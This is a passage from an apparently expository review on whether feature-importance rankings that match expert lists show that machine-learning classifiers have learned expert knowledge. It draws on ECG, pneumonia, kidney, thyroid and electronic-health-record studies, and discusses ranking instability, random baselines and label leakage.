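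where *d̄* is the average difference between the two features' scores over *M* models and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. A value below 1.96 means a tie. With 25 models, an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, *Z* is 1, so the features tie. If the average difference were 0.05, *Z* would be 2.5 and the analyst could rank them.

Averaging over 25 models is not always enough to rank two features reliably. Getting their order right 95 per cent of the time takes at least 2.71*s*²/*d̄*² models, where *d̄* is the mean difference in importance between the features and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. That is about 25 models when *d̄* is a third of *s*, but about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area. For this pair, the flip rate between averages of 25 models was still 30 per cent. The paper reports a rate of zero for averages of 50, but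 it had only 50 models, enough for just one such average.

Averaging still makes rankings much more consistent. On the breast cancer data, averaging over 30 seeds raised the correlation between repeated rankings from 0.376 to 0.862. A procedure that also varied the training settings and selected models that used different features raised it to 0.925. On the simulated data with linear effects, simple averaging did just as well as this procedure.

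An averaged ranking describes the classifiers that a training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital normally uses only one of them. If that classifier relies on area rather than perimeter, a ranking that places the two equally describes it inaccurately. A match between an averaged ranking and an expert list is therefore evidence about classifiers of this kind trained on these data, and only indirect evidence about the one in use.

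### Agreement at the top and over the whole ranking

Studies of stability often report one correlation for the whole ranking, which can hide changes among the few top features that people read. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured both the correlation and the overlap between top-five lists. They trained six models to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by truck or ship, using 5,964 shipments and 47 features. For each model, they compared the SHAP rankings from 20 training runs with different splits of the data. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of features in both top fives by the number in either. Two lists that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three have 3/7, or 0.43.

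The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. Boosting usually kept four or five of its top five features, while the network kept only two or three. But logistic regression, a linear model, had the highest correlation over all 47 features, at 0.92. The two tree methods averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 because many features with scores near zero kept changing places at the bottom of the ranking.

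Balfaqih and Arief found the opposite when they compared different models. Correlations between whole rankings were between 0.83 and 0.98, because all the models gave most features little importance. The average overlap between the models' top five features was only 0.44, although their accuracies were all between 83 and 87 per cent. Logistic regression and the smaller neural networks gave much of the importance to destinations such as Nigeria and Zambia, while the tree methods relied more on quantity, unit price and weight, and a freight specialist could find either list sensible.

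The rankings differed at least partly because the models used different features. Replacing a model's top five SHAP features with their average values changed the predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for five random features, so the rankings did identify features that each model used.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found similar disagreement in individual cases, even when two models made the same prediction. In 76.8 per cent of 93,510 comparisons across 20 datasets, the models' top three SHAP features differed in at least one place, and in 8 per cent they had none in common.

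Some rankings are much more reproducible. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that, on data from elite leagues, rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. These correlations also compare whole rankings, so they do not show how often the top few features changed.

### An odd result in particle physics

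Correlated features can also make a ranking misleading without any retraining. Particle colliders produce jets, sprays of particles that start from a quark or a gluon. Gluon jets usually contain more particles and are wider than quark jets. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) trained a network to tell the two apart using four measurements of simulated jets, including the number of particles, the width and a measure of how energy is spread within the jet. The SHAP values for the number of particles fitted the physics. Those for width had the wrong sign, so a narrow jet seemed to be evidence for a gluon.

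Vent and colleagues trace this to the correlation between width and particle number, not to a fault in the classifier. Narrow jets include quark jets with few particles and some gluon jets with many, and the network had correctly learned that a narrow jet with many particles is typical of a gluon. They used interventional SHAP, which ignores this correlation when it fills in the particle number. But the SHAP values may have described the network correctly. If narrowness favours a gluon once the particle number is known, width has to be interpreted together with particle number. In either case, a physicist who judged the network by these values would have doubted a sound classifier.

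The order of the features was also unreliable. The energy measure ranked first, although physicists expect particle number to matter most. When the researchers trained a network on a larger set of correlated measurements, particle number moved ahead and the SHAP values of the energy measure reversed direction. They finally chose three nearly uncorrelated measurements, and the ranking then agreed with the physics. Reducing the correlation makes the scores easier to interpret, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been with the original inputs, because the researchers used known physics to select the new ones.

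### Different scores for the same model

A ranking can change when the analyst switches scoring methods, even if the model and its inputs stay the same. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted methods as disagreeing if their top features differed, if the order of those features differed, or if a feature raised the prediction according to one method and lowered it according to another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86 per cent of the answers on how to resolve such disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of having no solution.

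In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the Spearman correlation for the order of those eight was only 0.52. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Comparing the top ten with an expert list would therefore give almost the same result with either method, but a discussion of the top feature would depend on which method was used.

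Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources of disagreement: how a method divides credit for interactions between features, and whether it accounts for correlations between them. In the freight study, SHAP and LIME gave opposite signs to the quantity in one shipment for most of the models. SHAP compared that quantity with typical quantities, while LIME estimated the effect of a slightly larger one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends calling a disagreement real only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat unknown features the same way, and that neither suffers from sampling error.

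### Comparing an unstable ranking with an expert list

Suppose specialists name one feature from each of three correlated pairs, and in each pair, either feature is equally likely to reach the top of the ranking, independently of the other pairs. On average, one training run in eight will put all three of the specialists' features at the top, and one in eight will put none there. The classifiers may be equally accurate and may use the same underlying information. If a study reports a single run, readers can't know which kind of run it was. Researchers who retrain until all three features are at the top will need eight runs on average.

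A mismatch is just as ambiguous. If experts name perimeter and the ranking shows area, the classifier is probably still using the size of the nuclei, with area as a proxy for perimeter. The next run might use perimeter instead.

However, a correlated proxy ranks above the expert's feature by chance only when it carries nearly as much information about the target. Caraker and colleagues simulated a target that depends on only one feature, and added a second feature with a correlation of 0.9 to the first. The true cause ranked first in all 50 repetitions. The proxy received about 7 per cent of the importance in single models and 9 per cent in averages over many models. If the expert's feature is an imprecise measurement and the proxy a more precise one, the proxy may rank higher in every run, and averaging will not change that.

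For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the importance of the whole group and describing its members as interchangeable. A comparison with experts could likewise count a match whenever the group contains a feature that the experts named. The result would then no longer depend on which member ranked first. But larger groups would match more easily, whatever the classifier has learned, because they are more likely to contain a named feature.

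## Studies that compare rankings with what experts use

A match between a ranking and an expert list is weak evidence that a classifier has learned expert knowledge if the same data would produce a match without that knowledge. To test this fourth premise of the argument, a study has to report how many of the available features the experts endorse and how well rankings made without a classifier match the experts' list. Mehari, Sundar and colleagues reported both in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) for the electrocardiogram, where textbooks state which measurements identify a condition.

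### Three heart conditions and twenty rankings

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. In each heartbeat, the P wave appears as the signal crosses the upper chambers, the QRS complex as it activates the main pumping chambers, and the T wave as those chambers recover. The researchers took the features that identify three conditions from a German textbook:

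- In first-degree atrioventricular block, the signal reaches the main chambers late. The only feature is the PR interval, the time from the P wave to the QRS complex, which exceeds 200 milliseconds.
- In complete right bundle branch block, the signal can't take its normal path to the right side of the heart. There are seven features: the duration of the QRS complex and the heights of six peaks in particular leads.
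- In complete left bundle branch block, the path to the left side is blocked. There are fourteen features: QRS duration and the heights of thirteen peaks.

A computer program took more than 770 measurements of each recording, and the researchers kept the 117 that a cardiologist would typically consider. They had 1,592 recordings for the first condition, 1,074 for the second and 1,072 for the third. Half of each set came from healthy people.

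The researchers trained five kinds of classifier to distinguish each condition from health, with test accuracies between 94.3 and 100 per cent. Fifteen of the twenty rankings came from these classifiers, through permutation importance, SHAP, LIME or the model's own parameters. The other five came directly from the data. All results are averages over five runs.

Mehari and colleagues compared a ranking with the textbook by scoring its top five features. A textbook feature earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth. They rescaled the maximum of 15 points to 100, so a ranking with textbook features in first, second and fourth place scores 100 × (5 + 4 + 2)/15, or about 73.

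They did not report what a random ranking would score, but it is easy to work out. If *k* of the 117 features count as correct, each place in a random ranking holds a correct feature with probability *k*/117, so the expected score is

$$\frac{100}{15}\,(5+4+3+2+1)\,\frac{k}{117} = \frac{100\,k}{117}$$

This gives 6 for right bundle branch block and 12 for left bundle branch block.

### Agreement on the PR interval

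For first-degree block, all twenty methods ranked the PR interval first. A random ranking would put it first one time in 117. No other feature had a correlation of 0.7 or more with the PR interval, so no close substitute could have outranked it.

Yet the classifiers almost certainly used more than the textbook's rule. Of the 796 patients, 236 had a measured PR interval of 200 milliseconds or less, and 23 of the 796 healthy people had a longer one. The rule would therefore classify only 84 per cent of the recordings correctly, presumably because the program measured the interval differently from the cardiologists who labelled the recordings. The best single threshold, 184 milliseconds, would classify 88 per cent correctly, while the classifiers reached 94 to 98 per cent on their test recordings.

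The extra accuracy seems to have come from the other features in the top five. QRS duration appeared in about nine of the twenty top-five lists, and the height of the T wave in lead I appeared in about eight. Cardiologists use neither to diagnose this condition. A classifier can therefore rank the experts' only feature first and still depend on features outside their rule.

### Right bundle branch block

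The table gives the scores for the two more complex conditions, with the random baseline in the first row. The "with correlated" columns also count any feature whose correlation with a textbook feature is at least 0.7 in absolute value.

| Ranking | Right block, textbook features | Right block, with correlated | Left block, textbook features | Left block, with correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 6 | 9 | 12 | 36 |
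| Neural network, permutation | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Neural network, LIME | 28 | 37 | 2 | 66 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 81 | 81 | 15 | 71 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 72 | 72 | 33 | 94 |
| Gradient boosting, SHAP | 67 | 67 | 33 | 93 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 80 | 80 | 33 | 75 |
| Chi-square test (no classifier) | 87 | 87 | 33 | 100 |
| Separation by each feature alone (no classifier) | 73 | 73 | 33 | 80 |

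The neural network classified every test recording of right bundle branch block correctly. Its score for agreement with the textbook was 10 when the researchers ranked its features by permutation importance, 28 with LIME and 81 with SHAP. Readers would conclude that the network had learned what cardiologists know if they saw only the SHAP ranking, and the opposite if they saw only the permutation ranking.

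The low permutation scores may result from the small test set and the overlap between features. With only about 107 test recordings and 117 features, shuffling one feature may not cause any extra errors, so many features could tie at zero. The software might then leave tied features in the order they appear in the file. The results for left bundle branch block fit this explanation, because permutation importance ranked the same uninformative feature 56th for all four kinds of classifier, with practically no variation between runs. A low score caused by such ties is not evidence that the network ignored the textbook features.

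The scores also changed between versions of the study. In a 2023 preprint based on single runs, Mehari and colleagues reported 0, 0 and 73 for the same network. They also reported that LIME ranked uninformative features near the top, but in the published version it ranked them close to the bottom for right bundle branch block. Chance in training can't explain all of this, because the chi-square test involves no training and its score still rose from 73 to 87. Something else in the analysis must have changed too.

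### Left bundle branch block and the T wave

For left bundle branch block, most SHAP rankings scored 33, the score for a ranking with one textbook feature in first place and none in the next four. That feature was probably QRS duration, which was in the top five for 17 of the 20 methods. The next most common features described the shape of the T wave in leads I and V6, and neither is on the textbook's list. Mehari and colleagues call this surprising because cardiologists diagnose the condition from the QRS complex alone.

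Counting correlated features as matches raises the score of the random forest's SHAP ranking from 33 to 94. But 42 of the 117 features then count, up from 14, so the expected score of a random ranking also rises, from 12 to 36.

The wider list also has a less obvious problem, which is that the researchers calculated the correlations over patients and healthy people together. Any two features that both differ sharply between the groups will then be correlated, even if they are unrelated within each group. The T wave in lead I has a single upright peak in 99 per cent of the healthy people, but is inverted or begins with a dip in 96 per cent of the patients. QRS duration separates the groups almost perfectly. If we assume that QRS duration is normally distributed, these figures imply that the difference between the groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.8, and the reported correlation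 is −0.82. Counting correlated features therefore comes close to counting every feature that clearly separates patients from healthy people, and an accurate classifier can hardly avoid using some of those.

The T-wave features could mean that the classifiers found a sign that cardiologists overlook. Mehari and colleagues also offer more ordinary explanations. Textbooks may list enough signs to make a diagnosis rather than every change that comes with the condition. In the preprint, they thought the altered QRS complex probably also changes the T wave. Another explanation is that the classifiers had an easier task than cardiologists, who must distinguish left bundle branch block from many other conditions, not only from a healthy heart. In the data on first-degree block, 48 per cent of the patients also lacked the normal upright T wave in lead I, so its absence would often fail to distinguish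 that condition from left bundle branch block.

The expert list depends on how researchers translate it into features. The textbook describes a "notched or monophasic" QRS complex in four leads, and Mehari and colleagues turned this into twelve peak heights. Two of these barely differ between patients and healthy people, at least when a single threshold is used to separate them. The highest textbook score for left bundle branch block, 60, came from a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between cases. Of those 60 points, 27 came from the model's second-ranked feature, the height of the second R peak in lead V6, which is one of the two uninformative heights. This match looks accidental, because the model also ranked the feature fourth for right bundle branch block, where it is neither informative nor on the textbook's list.

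### A ranking with no classifier behind it

Most of the SHAP scores are far above the random baseline, so luck does not explain them. The chi-square test is a stronger baseline. It measures how strong the evidence is that each feature's values, taken alone, differ between patients and healthy people, and it does not train a classifier. Yet its ranking matched the textbook at least as well as any of the SHAP rankings in all four columns of the table, and it had the highest total of all twenty methods when correlated features counted.

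We would expect this if the match comes from the data. Cardiologists settled on these signs because they differ between people with and without the condition, and the same signs differ in a large collection of recordings. Any procedure that looks for differences between the groups will therefore find many of these signs. The chi-square ranking scores 87 for right bundle branch block without containing a diagnostic rule, so a neural network's score of 81 can't show that the network contains one.

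Knowing which signs separate patients from healthy people is part of a cardiologist's knowledge, and the classifiers can reasonably be said to have acquired it. But this supports only the weakest claim, that the classifier uses the features doctors use.

A study could look for evidence that a classifier has learned more than a model-free ranking finds by counting only the matches that the model-free ranking misses. For example, a chi-square test would miss distance and patient type in the simplified welfare rule because they are informative only in combination. A classifier that ranked them high would have found something that the test could not. The electrocardiogram results contain little such evidence. Logistic regression's weights scored 93 for right bundle branch block, six points above the chi-square test, but only 60 for left bundle branch block with correlated features, where the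 chi-square test scored 100.

### Four classes at once

In *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2022), Aston, Mehari and colleagues tried a more realistic task with the same 117 features. They used 500 recordings of each condition and 500 healthy ones, and ranked the features for telling each class from the other three. All the classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate.

Eleven of the sixteen methods ranked the PR interval first for first-degree block. For the neural network, SHAP ranked it 33rd and LIME ranked it 36th. For right bundle branch block, logistic regression scored 0 with both SHAP and LIME, after scoring 80 and 82 in the comparison with healthy people. Mehari and colleagues later blamed the PR interval's poor rankings on the data preparation, since this study had not rescaled the features to a common range. If they are right, not rescaling was enough to move the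 only feature experts use for first-degree block from 1st place to 33rd, even though accuracy stayed high.

The chi-square test again did about as well as SHAP. With correlated features included, it scored 87 for right bundle branch block, while the four SHAP rankings scored 100, 87, 67 and 0. For left bundle branch block, it scored 60, while the SHAP rankings scored 87, 67, 60 and 7. Among the most common top features for left bundle branch block, the slope of the segment after the QRS complex and the height of the T wave in lead V1 had replaced the T-wave shapes.

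Aston and colleagues examined twelve methods in detail, and all twelve ranked QRS duration among the top five features for first-degree block, although it plays no part in that diagnosis. This is probably because a long QRS complex indicates one of the two bundle branch blocks, so a short one helps to rule them out. Cardiologists also rule out alternatives, but a textbook's list of signs for one condition does not include that step.

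### Three shared features in childhood pneumonia

Many comparisons use doctors' ratings instead of a textbook. *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studied 8,464 hospital admissions in Taiwan. In 1,166 of them, the child went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The study's best classifier, a random forest, predicted this outcome with an AUC of 0.987. Three physicians rated the importance of the features on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the SHAP ranking.

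The classifier's top ten features and the physicians' top ten had three in common: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and the lowest systolic blood pressure. The classifier's four most important features were the lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age and the lowest diastolic blood pressure, none of which were in the physicians' top ten. The physicians gave the highest ratings to immunodeficiency, low oxygen saturation and solid tumours.

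Liu and colleagues used up to 41 features but do not state how many the physicians rated. If they rated all 41, two unrelated top-ten lists would share an average of 2.4 features (10 × 10/41), and would share three or more in 46 per cent of cases. The overlap would have had to reach five features to have less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance. If the physicians rated fewer features, the overlap expected by chance would be larger.

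The overlap between top-ten lists is a crude measure, since it ignores the order within each list and treats diastolic and systolic blood pressure as unrelated. It also doesn't show whether high or low values of a feature raise the predicted risk. The children who went to intensive care had a lower median peak temperature than the others, 37.6 °C against 38.4 °C. A physician who saw temperature near the top of the ranking might assume the classifier had linked high fever to danger, when it may have learned the reverse.

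### Credit for matches, excuses for mismatches

Liu and colleagues took the three shared features as support for the classifier, writing that its explainability "further validates" their approach. To explain the mismatch over immunodeficiency and tumours, which the classifier ranked very low, they suggest that doctors may treat children with these conditions early, so that fewer of them need intensive care. This is plausible, and they rightly warn doctors to be careful with the classifier's predictions for these patients. But they counted the matches as evidence for the classifier without counting the mismatches against it.

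Evidence can't work in only one direction. Before the comparison, the probability that the classifier has learned expert knowledge must equal the average of its probabilities after the two possible results, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(K) = P(M)\,P(K \mid M) + P(\text{no } M)\,P(K \mid \text{no } M)$$

Suppose there is a 50 per cent probability that a classifier has learned expert knowledge and a 60 per cent probability that its feature ranking matches the experts' list. If a match would raise the first probability to 60 per cent, a mismatch has to lower it to 35 per cent. Researchers who would keep it at 50 per cent after a mismatch have no grounds for raising it after a match.

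Researchers can legitimately explain a mismatch if they test the explanation and apply the same reasoning to the matches. Liu and colleagues could have checked whether children with immunodeficiency were treated earlier and went to intensive care less often. If hospital practice can lower immunodeficiency's rank, it can also raise heart disease's rank, for instance if doctors send children with heart disease to intensive care as a precaution.

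*Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), a study of kidney transplants, shows the same pattern. Its model was trained on records of 3,382 patients. A clinician with more than 20 years of experience rated each of the model's features for three outcomes, without reference to the model. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the SHAP values was 0.62 for transplant loss, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death. The paper describes the correlation for transplant loss as "substantial alignment" and suggests that the correlation for death is lower because the dataset contains mostly kidney measurements.

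With 26 features, chance would rarely produce a correlation of 0.62, so this match is better supported than the one in the pneumonia study. But the approximate 95 per cent margins are wide, from 0.3 to 0.8 for transplant loss and from 0 to 0.7 for death, so the difference between the outcomes may be noise. The paper also doesn't compare the model's ranking with one produced without a model. The model's top two features, creatinine and a filtration rate, directly measure kidney function, and a simple test of association might well have ranked them first too.

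In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support*, the expert review found explanations for the two features that had not seemed to fit the disease. The abnormal breath sound probably came from the lung infections that these patients often have, which makes it consistent with the disease. "Tetanus" referred to vaccination records. A vaccination record is not a symptom, so its high rank should have raised doubts about what the classifier was using.

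### When the whole feature list comes from experts

The choice of candidate features may rule out a mismatch between a ranking and what experts use. Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026), in *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*, predicted whether thyroid nodules were cancerous. They trained their models on 432 operations from before 2019 and tested them on 429 later ones. All the models used the same twelve clinical predictors, taken from a model the team had already published.

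Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.838, a random forest 0.843 and gradient boosting 0.844. The same six features ranked highest in all three models: microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), a dark appearance on ultrasound, age, a low level of the hormone TSH, irregular margins and suspicious lymph nodes. The models had 14 candidate terms, because age and TSH each took two. Two sets of six picked at random from 14 would be identical once in 3,003 tries on average.

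The researchers did not ask specialists to rate the features. A thyroid specialist would probably approve of this list, but we would learn almost nothing about the models from that, because doctors had chosen all twelve predictors for their relevance to cancer and the specialist could object only to their order.

The agreement between the models is more informative, because the tree models can learn thresholds and combinations on their own and logistic regression can't. Fernández Alba and colleagues think the trees had little to find beyond the predictors' separate effects, and adding curves and interactions to the logistic regression did not improve it either. The shared ranking therefore mostly reflects how strongly each predictor is related to cancer in these patients. If a complex model's top features match an expert list no better than a simple formula's do, the match is no reason to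 credit the complex model with expertise the formula lacks.

### Experts as the standard for explanation methods

Some researchers use the same comparison to judge the explanation method instead. Mehari and colleagues call the cardiologists' features a "gold standard" and conclude that SHAP and LIME work well and permutation importance poorly. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, in *Matching the expert’s knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure* (2025), did the same with data from machines that make tissue paper. Specialists rated the importance of each production feature as low, medium or high. The researchers measured how often SHAP and their own method matched these ratings, and their method did better in most of the tests.

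A random ranking would get 36 per cent of the levels right for the thickness of the paper ("bulk") and 38 per cent for its resistance, figures that the study does not give. Both methods' results matched the specialists' judgements less closely for resistance, which Alfeo and colleagues attribute partly to the classifier's lower accuracy on that task. A low score could therefore come from either a classifier that has learned less or a poor explanation method.

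A single comparison can't show both that the ranking method is sound and that the classifier has learned expert knowledge. Researchers who conclude from a match that the method is sound have to assume that the classifier relies on what experts rely on, and those who conclude that the classifier has learned expert knowledge have to assume that the method is sound. If one group chooses SHAP because its rankings agree with experts, and another group then uses SHAP to show that its classifier agrees with experts, part of the agreement comes from the choice of method.

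*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) tested LIME rankings on artificial data in which some features determined the target and others were redundant, made by combining the first group and adding noise. It measured how well the rankings agreed with the features that determined the target and, separately, with those the random forest relied on. When the redundant features contained little noise, the forest relied on them, so the rankings agreed much better with the forest than with the truth. The two measures became similar only when noise made up at least 70 per cent of the redundant features.

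The result may also depend on the kind of model. In spectroscopy, which identifies substances by how they interact with light, *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026) compared explanation methods by how often they highlighted parts of the spectrum that experts consider plausible. Over eight datasets, SHAP matched the experts about as well as the paper's own method for one kind of model, but for two others SHAP's agreement rate was lower than that method's by a median of about 0.42.

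### Better ways to ask experts

The way researchers collect expert opinions can also make a ranking seem to agree with experts more than it does. For *SIM-Shapley* (2025), an emergency physician reviewed only the top-ranked features of a model that predicts deaths in hospital and found them plausible. The paper cites this as support for its method. But all 56 of the model's variables were in common use in emergency departments, so the physician might have found the bottom-ranked features just as plausible.

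*Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* describes a design that avoids this problem. The researchers drew 30 features from high, middle and low positions in a model's rankings and shuffled them. Five physicians, who knew neither the rankings nor the purpose of the exercise, scored each feature's clinical relevance from 1 to 5. The scores support the ranking only if the high-ranked features score better than the low-ranked ones. Adding the top features from a chi-square test to the mixture would also show whether the model's top features are any better than those from a method that involves no learning.

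Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with those of experts on the same patients. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* did this for genetic tests in patients with known or suspected blood cancers. The model's top SHAP features included patient age and other factors that blood specialists often use, so comparing only the lists of factors would have suggested a match. The model's predictions correlated with the clinicians' estimates, but less strongly than the estimates of two groups of clinicians correlated with each other. The authors conclude that the model makes "distinct use of the data" and does not simply copy a physician's approach.

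## Expert judgement already present in the data

A ranking may agree with experts because experts already put their knowledge into the data, a possibility the fifth premise rules out. In medicine this happens in four ways. Experts choose which features to record, set the rules that produce the labels, and leave traces of their decisions in patients' records. They also treat the patients, which changes the outcomes a classifier learns to predict.

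### Experts choose and prepare the features

A ranking can contain only features that somebody decided to record. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviews 19 studies, eight of which used the same public dataset of 400 patients and about 25 features. All eight reported blood sugar, haemoglobin and creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood) among their predictors. None reported body mass index, although four of the other eleven studies did. The review treats predictors that recur across studies as more reliable, but these eight studies had to choose from the same short list of mostly routine medical tests. As in the thyroid study, a specialist would approve of almost any ranking of that list.

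Experts can also shape the values of a feature. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 features. Their model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a reader can see how each value changes the predicted risk. No patient had a recorded heart rate from 40 to 120 beats per minute. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered 0 for every rate that seemed normal, and 91 per cent of patients had a 0. The model's curve for heart rate was flat from 40 to 120, which could be mistaken for evidence that it had learned which rates are harmless.

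For an earlier analysis of the same data, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into clinically meaningful ranges, ten of them for age. A model trained on such ranges will have thresholds that doctors find sensible because the only thresholds available are the ones the experts set. The ranges also reduced the accuracy of Caruana and colleagues' model, whose AUC was about 0.01 lower with them than with the exact values.

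### Experts define the label

If experts produced the labels with a rule, a classifier can recover the rule from the labels. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) reports an extreme case in two public autism-screening datasets. Each contains answers to a ten-item questionnaire, with each answer scored 0 or 1, and a label for autistic traits. Among the 1,054 toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the total score is above 3. Among the 6,075 older children and adults, it is positive approximately when the total is at least 6.

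Earlier studies of these data reported accuracies above 95 per cent. Any reasonable classifier should achieve this, because it only has to add up the scores for ten questions. An importance ranking would put those questions at the top, in an order that depends mostly on how the answers vary, since each question counts for one point. Autism specialists would approve of every one, even if the questionnaire were bad at identifying autism, because the label records the screening result and not a diagnosis. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the questions and kept only background information such as age, sex and family history, gradient boosting reached an AUC of 0.766.

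Kidney disease is a less complete case. Doctors define it by albumin in the urine and by the kidneys' filtration rate, which they usually estimate from creatinine. In 14 of the 19 studies that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, the features included these defining measurements along with close substitutes, and average accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent in the other five. The studies used different datasets, and one of the five also used albumin, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of circularity alone. In Hossain and colleagues' own experiment, adding the defining measurements raised the accuracy of four models by between 1.25 and 7.5 points, though all four were above 92 per cent without them. However large the effect on accuracy, a ranking with creatinine at the top matches the textbook because the textbook's definition produced the labels.

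Experts can build their knowledge into labels without a written rule. Cardiologists who label electrocardiograms by eye, for example, base each label on the signs they know.

### Orders, test times and billing codes

When a worried doctor orders a test, the order enters the record even if nobody writes down the worry, and a classifier can use the order as a warning sign.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, measured how well such traces predict three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived. Survival was higher among those tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0 per cent for a low count and 91.4 per cent for a high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests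 in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill.

For each type of test, Agniel and colleagues compared two simple models, both adjusted for age, sex and race. One used the result, and the other used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of the 174 types of test in which either model helped. These models considered one test at a time, so a classifier with hundreds of results might rely less on timing. Some blood values also have a natural daily rhythm, so the hour doesn't reflect only doctors' decisions. The effects of testing decisions can also be mistaken for a biological rhythm. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock, but that came at least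 partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

An importance ranking may not separate a test's result from the decision to order it. In the pneumonia data, blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, was 0 for most patients because nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The feature also contained real measurements, and high values raised the predicted risk. A ranking would show only "blood urea nitrogen", which a doctor would take for a sign of kidney damage.

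Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained neural networks on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The data listed the tests, drugs and services ordered on the first day, along with basic facts about the patient and the hospital, but no test results, other measurements or doctors' notes. The table compares the networks' AUCs with those of an earlier study that used full medical records.

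| Outcome | Billing data only | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The similar results show that high accuracy is possible without any measurement of the patient's body. They don't prove that classifiers with full records rely on doctors' orders, since measurements could supply much of the same information. The comparison is also rough because the earlier study covered only two hospitals. Some of the accuracy came from age and other facts known on admission.

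Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An order for a troponin test shows that a doctor suspects a heart attack. Cardiologists who saw "troponin" near the top of a ranking would probably assume the classifier was using the test result, but it may be using the order. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the classifier still predicts a high risk.

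Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) published rankings of this kind in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*. They predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals use for billing. Their data covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2 per cent ended in death, and all three models reached an AUC of at least 0.97. A random forest ranked "encounter for palliative care" first and "do not resuscitate" second, while gradient boosting ranked "do not resuscitate" first and palliative care fourth.

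Doctors would agree that these codes are associated with death, because they usually make such decisions when they expect the patient to die. Hospitals also finalise the codes only after the patient has left or died, so the codes can't be used to make predictions during the stay. Yet 37 of the 92 published studies that Ramadan and colleagues checked had used codes from an admission to predict events in that same admission. Surprisingly, a superficial injury to the cornea ranked as high as 17th in the boosting model, perhaps because doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise doing well.

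Developers can remove late codes by using only information that was available at the time of the prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that this does not remove clinical judgement from the data. An order may already be in the record at that time, but it exists only because a doctor suspected something. Deleting the orders is not enough either, because a doctor who suspects something may also have the patient's pulse and blood pressure measured more often. They add that feature importance cannot establish how much clinical judgement contributed to a model's performance.

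### Treatment that makes a dangerous condition look safe

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. As Caruana and colleagues recount, one program learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

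Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight.

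Caruana and colleagues' newer model reproduced the asthma pattern and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they did not test this.

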